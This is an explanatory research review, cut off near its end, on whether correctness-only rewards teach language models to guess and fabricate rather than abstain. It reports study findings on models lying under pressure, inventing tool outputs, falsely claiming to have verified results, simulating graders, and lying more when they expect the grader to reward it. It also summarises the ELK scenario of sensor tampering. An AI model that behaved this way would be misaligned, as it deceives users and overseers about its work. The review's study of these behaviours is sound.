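# Can outcome-only rewards distinguish honest mistakes from fabrication?

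## Honest mistakes, fabrications and how models are rewarded

A large language model generates text one fragment at a time, having learned from a large body of writing which fragments tend to follow others. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks, but some of what the models state is false. Developers train them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use outcome-only rewards, which score only the final output by comparing it with a reference answer or running a test. These rewards give an honest mistake and a fabrication the same score, so it is unclear whether they can teach a model to avoid fabrication in particular.

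### One wrong date of birth

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Answers that scatter like this suggest that the model had no date to give. A single wrong date is harder to interpret. Suppose a user asks when some minor politician was born and the model wrongly replies "3 July". The model may have learned that date from its training text, since large collections of text contain many factual errors and models reproduce some of them. Or the text may have given the correct date once or never, and the model produced a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues show that this second case should be common. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text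 appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A third possibility is that the model had the right date and gives it in reply to other prompts, but gave a different one here.

The learned wrong date is an honest mistake, meaning a false statement that the model's own information supports, made with the confidence that this information warrants. The invented date is a fabrication, meaning the model presents something as known or done without an adequate basis or despite information against it. For example, a coding assistant fabricates when it reports running tests it never ran. A lie is a fabrication that the model's own information contradicts.

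If the model had the right date, whether its error was a lie or a slip depends on what happened as it answered. If the right date was available at that moment and the model asserted another one anyway, it lied. But a model sometimes fails to retrieve information it has stored, much as a person can blurt out the wrong month for a sister's birthday. If the stored date did not influence the answer, and whatever did influence it pointed to 3 July, the error is a slip, which counts as an honest mistake so long as the model did not overstate its confidence.

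A fabricated answer can be correct by chance, as an invented birthday will be about once in 365 tries. Whether a false answer is deceptive depends partly on how the model presents it. The grading rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not count a false answer as deception if the model labels it as incorrect or frames it as a demonstration. It also does not count a miscalculation unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead.

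The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its history. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took 142 factual questions and removed from each the thing it was about, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody can know the answer to that. Five open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions of the questions, three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think", and the models hedged wrong answers to the gutted questions about as often as wrong answers to the complete ones. As a detector of error, hedging scored an AUROC of 0.56. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

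### Honesty and accuracy

A model's statement is accurate if it matches the world and honest if it matches the model's own information. The learned wrong date is therefore inaccurate but honest, while the lucky guess is accurate but dishonest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about whole models, which can be often right yet dishonest, or sometimes wrong yet honest.

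Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests that claim to measure honesty in fact measure accuracy. Their test separates the statement a model makes under pressure, the belief it reports without pressure, and the truth. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief, and is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A more knowledgeable model is therefore not necessarily more honest, at least under the kind of pressure their prompts apply.

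Definitions of lying usually also require that the speaker intend the listener to believe the falsehood. Ren and colleagues include this condition but, instead of checking it for each model, write prompts in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a lie, which is a knowing falsehood that serves some goal, from a hallucination, which is unintentional. This distinction is useful for studying lies, but it groups honest mistakes and baseless inventions together as hallucinations, and an outcome-only reward also fails to separate them.

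### Sorting errors by what the model knows

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) sorts wrong answers by whether the model had the right one. It covers three small open models and two collections of trivia questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. An error is labelled HK− if the model lacks the right answer and HK+ if the model has it but still answers incorrectly.

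They put each question to the model six times, once taking its most probable answer and five times sampling with some randomness. If none of the six answers was right, they counted the error as HK−. They set aside questions with mixed results, around 5% of the total. If all six were right, they counted the model as knowing the answer and asked the question again with an altered prompt. Some alterations were mild, such as an added request for accurate answers or a chatty persona. The harshest placed several other questions with wrong answers before the real question. If the model now answered wrongly, they counted the error as HK+.

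The three models never found the right answer to about 30% of the TriviaQA questions. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) counted about 62% for Natural Questions. The models made HK+ errors in 4% to 24% of the cases where they knew the answer. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B made 7,356 HK− errors, compared with 842 HK+ errors under the mild request for accuracy and 1,675 under the harshest prompt. In one of the mild cases, it changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful.

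The sorting seems to track a real difference. An extra instruction to be factual corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors and at most about 3% of HK− errors. Part of that gap follows from the definition of an HK+ error, which is one that a different prompt avoids. The follow-up includes a less circular test, which directly pushed the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected roughly 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors, so the gap was narrower but HK+ errors were still easier to correct.

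By the definitions above, the split between HK− and HK+ does not match the split between honest ignorance and dishonesty. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues come close to equating the two when they borrow an older distinction between untruth and dishonesty and describe their HK+ cases as the "dishonest" ones. But a request for accuracy gives a model no reason to lie about Greenland, and the Arctic fox answer looks like a slip. Another of their prompts describes a student called Bob who only needs to pass a test and "will try his best". A model that gives a wrong answer there may be slipping, or may be playing a weak student. HK− is also mixed, since it contains both the politician's birthday that the model learned wrongly and the one that it made up on the spot.

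Measuring certainty is of limited help in telling honest mistakes from fabrications. *HACK* adds certainty as a second axis, measured for instance by the probability the model assigns to the first word of its answer, and finds that 9% to 43% of HK+ errors come with high certainty. But the paper offers two explanations for a confident HK− error, a memorised falsehood or a confident fabrication, and the certainty score is high in both cases.

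Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, get somewhat further by letting the model admit uncertainty. They re-asked each missed question in many rewordings that added no information. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the model never answered correctly or expressed doubt on 36% of the missed questions. The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. That share fell to 4%, and nearly all the difference moved into a category for questions where the model expressed uncertainty at least once. The share of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one rewording hardly changed, from 62% to 64%.

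So most of the errors that no rewording could fix were probably guesses that the model would retract if given the chance. The remaining 4% are more likely to be sincere false beliefs, though a fabrication that the model kept repeating would look the same. However, a single admission of not knowing, under any of the conditions, was enough to move a question out of the confident group, and a model may say "I don't know" simply because the prompt suggested it.

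The two studies also disagree about which kind of error is more common, probably in large part because they use different thresholds for deciding that a model knows an answer, though their questions and models differ too. Simhi and colleagues require six right answers out of six, which makes HK+ errors a small minority. Kim and colleagues accept one right answer under any rewording, which makes recoverable errors the majority, but some of those single successes may be luck. Anyone who wants to reward a model for admitting ignorance has to choose such a threshold. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) define an honest model as one that answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't know. They acknowledge that they cannot observe knowledge, so they use the share of correct answers over repeated attempts as a stand-in.

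### What "belief" can mean for a model

All of these definitions depend on the idea that a model has information of its own, which many researchers call belief. Others object to the word because models can take contradictory actions when the same problem is framed differently, their stated beliefs sometimes don't match their actions, and the probabilities they report can break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026) set out these objections in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and reply that people do all of this too.

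They then applied one philosophical view of belief, on which a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it does. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They used some of the outputs to fit a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

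This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, meaning one underlying quantity that shapes many different answers. The evidence covers yes-or-no unknowns rather than dates of birth, and it does not show where in the model such a quantity sits. The inferred belief also often changed when the researchers let a model reason for a while and then asked it again, so a belief may belong to a single conversation rather than to the model itself.

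Working definitions in the rest of the field are more modest. Ren and colleagues treat the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, provided the answer stays consistent across repeated and related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record no belief, so a false statement does not count as a lie. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays were clearly fabricated, but this test would not count them as lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) concedes that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. Under one of its criteria, which is based on training, a model believes a statement if it predicts some training text well and could not have done so without learning that the statement is true.

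Şenol and colleagues avoid the issue by asking questions whose answers the model should not have, such as those about invented people or about events after its training ended. A confident, specific answer then counts against the model without any need for a theory of belief. The method works only where the experimenter controls what the model could have learned, which is rarely the case for an ordinary user's question.

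### How training and scoring work

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a huge collection of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to what comes next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Nothing in this process marks a sentence as true or false. All later training is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning.

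In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. The simplest score is a binary correctness reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention (a reply such as "I don't know"). A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining.

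A common algorithm for turning these scores into learning is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's score is compared with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the rest less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In this form, the algorithm has no other source of information about the answers, so the update can't reflect anything the score leaves out.

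Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Because calibration is measured over many answers, it can't show whether one particular wrong date was a mistake or a fabrication.

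Some researchers look for signs of how an error arose in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers of this type to distinguish correct answers, errors made despite knowing the answer (HK+) and errors made from lack of knowledge (HK−). On TriviaQA, the classifiers were right in 60% to 70% of cases under the harshest prompt and about half under the milder ones, compared with a third for guessing. The activations therefore carry some trace of how an error arose, though researchers dispute whether a probe can read a belief from them.

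## What a correctness reward can see in principle

### Same answer, different beliefs

Suppose a politician's birthday is 12 May, and two models both answer 3 July, one because it learned the wrong date and the other because it made one up. An outcome-only reward depends only on the output and the reference answer, which are the same for both models, so both score 0. If the birthday were 3 July, both would score 1, even though the second model made up its answer.

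The training update depends on each model's internal numbers as well as on the score, so the two models may change in different ways, but nothing in the score favours the sincere one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a training objective based only on behaviour cannot directly reward a model for saying what it believes. More elaborate grading doesn't help if the grader still sees only the output. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, a model must declare whether a statement is provable and support its verdict. A checker that rejects a proof can't distinguish a failed attempt at a provable statement from a bluff about an unprovable one, so it gives both the same reward.

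This argument applies only where the outputs are identical. Beliefs usually affect what a model says, and over many questions different outputs can earn different average rewards. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee follows them, the referee makes an honest mistake. Suppose an infallible video review later checks every decision, and the referee gets a point for each correct one. Following the linesmen earns an average of 0.99 points per decision, while ruling the opposite way earns 0.01. This scoring rewards the referee for acting sincerely on their beliefs, even though the review has no information about those beliefs.

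A correctness reward therefore discourages lying, at least when the reference answers are true. A model that has the right date but states another loses a point. But Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the speaker considers most probable, which is looser than the definition above. A model with almost no information about a birthday might still assign one date a slightly higher probability than the rest. Naming that date would be honest by their definition, but presenting it as known would be a fabrication. Unlike the referee, who has to rule one way or the other, the model could have said "I don't know".

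### Why guessing pays

Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. Under a binary correctness reward, guessing gets p on average and abstaining gets 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. This holds even for a birthday guessed at random, where p is about 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some answer must be right, so at least one plausible answer has some chance of being right, and giving it is better than abstaining. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing is still better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

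The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this could affect training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the politician's birthday, abstaining in four and inventing dates in the other four, one of which happens to be right. The group's average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky date gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each, so training makes abstentions less likely, just as it does wrong dates. If none of the guesses is right, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. An abstention can never get a positive advantage under this reward. The effect should be small for birthdays, where lucky guesses are rare, and larger for questions where the model can narrow the answer down to a few options.

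Developers also compare finished models by accuracy, which creates the same incentive to guess. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer containing factual errors. A developer who selects training methods by such scores will tend to choose ones that encourage guessing, even if the training reward itself does not.

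Kalai and colleagues trace the invented dates themselves to an earlier stage, pretraining, by relating the production of valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as the judge if we count a statement as valid when the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. The researchers consider this judge's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random errors. They prove that the model produces errors at a rate at least about twice as high, minus some correction terms that are usually small for facts like birthdays.

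Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so a model can easily tell right ones from wrong ones and seldom invents them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the model never saw a person's birthday, the right date looks no more plausible than the 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned to write fluent statements about birthdays will then often give a wrong date. The share of facts that appear exactly once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

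The proof assumes the training text contains no errors, so it leaves out the honest mistakes a model copies from false sources. It also assumes the model is roughly calibrated, as pretraining encourages it to be. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly. Post-training could therefore remove many invented answers by teaching the model when to abstain, but a binary correctness reward encourages it to guess.

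### Penalties for wrong answers

An obvious remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer while still giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) On the SimpleQA figures above, a penalty of 1 reverses the ranking of OpenAI's two models: per hundred questions, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

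Rewarding the model for abstaining has the same effect. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the threshold is again 75%. The two schemes are equivalent under GRPO because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, and neither change affects GRPO's advantages.

A penalty for wrong answers still gives the same score to a sincere wrong date and an invented one, but it changes which questions the model should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. If a model is 90% confident in a wrongly learned date, it would estimate its expected score for answering at 0.6, so it should answer. If it is guessing with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, its expected score is almost -3, so it should abstain. The penalty can therefore reduce fabrication even though the grader never identifies a fabrication.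 This works only if the model can estimate its own chances reasonably well and learns to act on the estimate. Some rewards use these estimates more directly by also scoring a probability that the model states.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, for example by telling the model that a mistake loses 3 points and that it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. When the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do well at every level. Otherwise, a model that suits one situation will answer too rarely or too often in another.

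In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more often as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but they remained badly overconfident. At the levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it doesn't show how much training with stated penalties could help.

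The same experiment shows how scoring on accuracy alone can discourage a useful fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions stated a penalty, the same fix improved every model's score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. In ordinary use, a model would have to infer how serious a mistake would be.

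### Claims that nobody grades

A penalty for wrong answers affects only the part of the output that the grader checks. Suppose a coding assistant submits a program and adds that it ran the full set of tests first. The grader runs its own tests, the program passes, and the assistant scores 1. It would have scored 1 whether or not it had run the tests, and even if it hadn't mentioned them. Similarly, a model that gives the right birthday and claims to have found it in a parish register scores the same whether or not the claim is true. Increasing the penalty changes neither score, because both final answers are right.

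The score gives the model no direct reason to make such claims either. But GRPO, in its usual form, applies one advantage to the whole output. If the program passes, training reinforces the sentence about the tests along with the code, whether or not the sentence is true. The model could therefore keep claiming to have checked things, or claim it more often, simply because such claims tend to accompany good answers. Whether bluffing becomes more common during training depends on how often it is rewarded compared with honest work.

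Grading the extra claims would catch some fabrications but would not show which were lies. A model that invents a reference without representing any difference between real and invented ones would be fabricating but not lying, a possibility that *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out.

### False reference answers

So far the reference answers have been true, but suppose the answer key wrongly gives 3 July and the model has the correct date, 12 May. The model would score 0 for answering honestly and could score 1 by lying and answering 3 July.

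Whether an error in the answer key teaches the model to lie depends on whether the model can predict it. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody could foresee, from learnable ones. If a typist occasionally enters a random wrong date, the true date is still the model's best guess about what the key contains, so the model loses an occasional point but gains nothing by changing its answers. A key that repeats a popular misconception is a bigger problem, because a capable model may know both the truth and the misconception.

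Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the answer key containing the misconception and 10% to it containing the truth. Under a binary correctness reward, repeating the misconception earns 0.9 points on average and telling the truth earns 0.1. With a penalty of 3 points for answers marked wrong, repeating the misconception earns 0.6, abstaining earns 0, and telling the truth earns −2.6. The penalty that discouraged baseless guessing therefore increases the advantage of repeating the misconception over telling the truth from 0.8 points to 3.2.

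Friedl and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that fully maximises its reward will give the answer the evaluator would accept, even when it believes something else. Real training doesn't produce perfect maximisers, so a few errors in an answer key need not have much effect. But the result means that the problem would get worse with better optimisation and as models understood the grader better.

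### Graders that a model can fool

Many tasks have no answer key, so a person or another language model has to grade the output. These graders can also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports an error in a rubric for questions that the available evidence cannot settle. An early version counted it as honest to reply confidently that vitamin D does not reduce mortality.

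The best-known analysis of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People then choose the actions whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage would also look good if the actions replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor would have to take the tampering into account to predict that footage correctly, so in some sense it has the information people need, and the problem is to get the system to report it.

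The simplest approach is to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the right answers in cases they fully understand and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with its prediction of what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe.

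The two reporters give the same answers and get the same score in every case that people judge correctly. They differ only when the footage fools people, and in those cases nobody can supply the right label. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores higher than the honest reporter.

One possible fix is to have a person secretly stage some tampering and label the case. That person knows the right label even though an onlooker would be fooled, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker would get the case wrong. Christiano and colleagues reply that training might instead produce a reporter that simulates an exceptionally thorough onlooker, who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would get the staged cases right but still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues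 deliberately look for the worst case and reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail but not how often it would.

The same caution applies to the main theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which formalises the problem. They assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method doesn't favour any one model over another if both perform perfectly in training. They prove that such a method may produce a model that simulates the evaluator. For instance, a model might learn from an engineer's correct labels to say whether code works. If later code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the model might report the bug or say, as the engineer would, that the code works. Either behaviour is consistent with perfect performance in training. The theorem doesn't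 establish how likely each outcome is, and it doesn't cover training methods that favour honest models.

### Is honesty simpler to learn?

Training might favour honest models without anyone designing it to. A model has to work out what is true to do its job, so reporting the result should take little extra computation. Simulating the evaluator also requires working out what someone else would believe. If training tends to find the simpler solution, it should find the honest one. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible at first sight that a model would most naturally answer by translating its own understanding. A language model has also learned many ways of answering before reinforcement learning starts. If it already strongly tends to answer truthfully, a modest number of bad labels may not change that.

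But the difficulty of translation depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it tracks what is at every point in space, checking whether the diamond is in the vault only requires looking through those points. If it uses terms that people have no words for, the translation could be long and complicated, while simulating a person would be no harder than in the first case. Language models also get a lot of practice at something close to simulation, since pretraining consists largely of predicting what people would write.

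Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to make training favour the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of randomness for choosing among situations a person would consider consistent with the footage. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is also simpler and faster than the direct translator.

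The argument that honesty is simpler is fairly strong for birthdays, because a date needs no translation and predicting an answer key's errors takes extra knowledge that rarely increases the reward. The argument is weaker for claims that graders can't check well, especially after a model has trained extensively under similar graders and learned what they accept.

Further reinforcement learning seems to have made honesty in OpenAI's o3 line of models more dependent on what the model thought the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models from an earlier and a later stage of this training. The researchers trained versions of each to believe either that the grader rewards completing the task while leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to lie, including one that involved falsifying a log.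 A firmly honest model should behave much the same under both beliefs. The earlier models showed only a small difference, but the later ones were much more willing to lie when they believed the grader would reward it. The comparison doesn't isolate which rewards caused the change, so it can't show that correctness rewards alone would have the same effect.

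## Training runs that reward only correct answers

Researchers can isolate the effect of a correctness reward by training a model with that reward alone and comparing its behaviour before and after. These experiments have mostly measured two behaviours that don't affect the score: whether the model still abstains when it cannot answer, and whether it admits that an attempt has failed.

### Problems with no answer

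Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models decline to answer unsolvable maths problems. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini model make some of them unsolvable by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

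In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The rewritten version omits that the numbers start with 1, so many answers fit. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% unanswerable. Their agreement with each other was only moderate, since it can take real mathematical work to tell whether a competition problem still has a solution.

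They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, to train four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Three were from the Qwen2.5 family and one was a Llama model. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

All four models abstained much less after ordinary training, which used only solvable problems. Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a separate set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. The largest relative drops were more than 80%, though from starting rates that were already low. Across the four models and three tests, a trained model still abstained on more than 10% of the questions in only one case. On the blackboard problem, one trained model fabricated an answer of 37 by assuming there were 18 numbers, which nothing in the problem supports.

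The result is consistent with guessing having a higher expected reward than abstaining, since every training problem had an answer and training included no cases in which abstaining was right.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those. This is still an outcome-only reward, with "I don't know" as the reference answer for some questions. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. On a set of unanswerable general questions, such as where all aliens are located, it abstained on 99%, compared with 9%. Accuracy usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, but it fell by 10 on one small set of competition problems.

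The remedy largely failed for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which abstained on 4% of the word problems after the same training. It learned to abstain only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. This may be because a model that almost never says "I don't know" gives the reward few examples to reinforce.

It is also unclear how far the recovered abstentions reflect the model's knowledge of its own limits. The tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics, so they can't show whether the model that abstained on 99% of the unanswerable general questions had also stopped answering general questions it could get right. The training labels also depended on the problem, not on what the model knew. A model can learn from them to recognize when a problem lacks a necessary fact without learning to recognize when it doesn't know the answer to a complete question,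 such as one about a politician's birthday.

### The reward and the reasoning it encourages

Other experiments also find less abstention after this kind of training, but suggest that the reward is only part of the cause. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. On most types of unanswerable question, the model got better at abstaining as it learned to imitate good answers and then to produce answers people preferred. It got worse after the final stage, which used RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) likewise found more hallucination after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

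However, a model can become less likely to abstain without any reinforcement learning of its own. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-32B on factual questions. The ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version trained only to imitate reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, left 76 unanswered, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that all three attempted, accuracy stayed at about 17%. Tu and colleagues conclude that such costs are "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR". But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitating model may have copied a habit that a reward originally produced.

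Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the reasoning more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct requests that it could fulfil only with a software tool, such as one for the current time in a village, but provided no tools. In 34.8% of cases the model behaved as if it had one, for example by making up a clock function and its output. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics alone raised this rate. Reinforcement learning on tool-using tasks, in which the model had to reason before acting, raised it to 90.2%. With the same data and reward but no reasoning step, the rate rose only to 41.4%.

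So the same reward can produce very different amounts of fabrication depending on how the model reaches its answers. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, with an average reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so some of the extra fabrication may have come from more effective training in general.

### Admitting that an attempt failed

A model that fails to solve a problem can still be honest about the result. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour, which they call failure disclosure, in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check the result exactly, and the model could check it by redoing the arithmetic.

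One puzzle asks for 10 from the numbers 3, 5, 18 and 19. (One solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)).) Three failed attempts at it all score 0. In the first, a model tried several combinations and then said it had found no exact solution. In the second, a model submitted 18 + 19 − 3 × 5, which equals 22, without comment. In the third, the model said it had reached 10 and "verified" the result, but submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15 and uses the wrong numbers.

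Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to imitate 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports so that it could already admit failure. To make the reports, they had a model search for solutions to puzzles with unreachable targets, stopped it after at least eight attempts and added a short, accurate admission of failure.

They then trained the model for 300 steps with a form of GRPO that rewarded only correct solutions. They did this 20 times from the same starting point, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the puzzles and the randomness in the model's answers. Afterwards they tested each of the 20 resulting models on the same 20 puzzles, giving it each puzzle 24 times.

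The models ended up about equally good at Countdown, succeeding in 34.0% to 49.0% of attempts. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The standard deviation of that share was 3.9 times that of the success rate. The researchers found a similar contrast in OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, and on a task of finding the shortest path through a grid.

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
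|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, told to report failure | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |

Results for the larger models are harder to interpret because their solve rates also varied more. The 32B experiment rules out one explanation for the instability, that it comes from teaching the model to report failures just before reinforcement learning. In that experiment, the researchers skipped this step and asked for failure reports in the prompt instead. Some other models, including Gemma and Phi, didn't show the same large spread in small tests with three runs each.

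These figures come from a program that searches for phrases such as "unable to find", so it misses some admissions that are worded differently. After correcting for this with blind readings of the 32B model's answers, the researchers put its range at 17.3% to 100%. For the 1.5B model, using the broadest definition of an admission reduced the standard deviation from 0.185 to 0.113. Differences in wording therefore explain some of the measured variation, but a good deal remains.

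When the model failed without admitting it, it either falsely claimed success or silently gave a wrong answer. Across the 20 runs of the 1.5B model, false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, averaging 18%, and silent wrong answers averaged another 14%. At 7B, false claims of success ranged from 2% to 59% of failures.

### Unconstrained more than punished

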